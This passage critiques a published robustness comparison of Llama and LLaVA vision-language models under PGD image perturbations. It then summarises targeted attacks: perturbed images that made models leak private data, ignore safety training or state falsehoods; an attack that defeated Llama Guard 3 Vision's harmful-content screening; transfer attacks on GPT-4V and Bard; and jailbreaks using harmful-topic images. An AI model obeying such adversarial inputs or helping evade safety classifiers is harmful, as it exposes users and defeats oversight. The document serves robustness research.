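The table doesn't support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama is the more robust model. They based it on Llama's smaller loss of accuracy at large budgets. But Llama's accuracy under attack rises between 8/255 and 128/255, which is one of the 2018 warning signs, although the sample's margin of error of three to four points could explain much of the rise. Its starting accuracy is also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, so the test setup was probably at fault. LLaVA still answers half the questions correctly at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole picture. A model can guess some of the answers without the picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches,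 but the attack also ran for at most 30 steps. The drops of 8 to 10 points at 8/255 therefore probably understate how vulnerable both models are.

Targeted attacks have done much more damage. Fox and colleagues recount that in 2023 Bailey and others used perturbed images to make a LLaVA model output exact strings, leak private information, ignore its safety training or state false facts, with success rates above 80%. Schlarmann and Hein controlled another model's captions with perturbations of at most 1/255. In Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens conversations for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the model's error rate on such content from 21% to 70%. Perturbations also transferred to commercial systems that the attackers could only query, succeeding on 45% of images for GPT-4V and 22% for Google's Bard. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures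 can't be read as failure rates for current ones.

Easier attacks exist here as well. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which unperturbed generated pictures related to a harmful request raised the success rate of attacks on a LLaVA model by more than 30% on average. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the attack in an innocent-looking picture may have little use for PGD.
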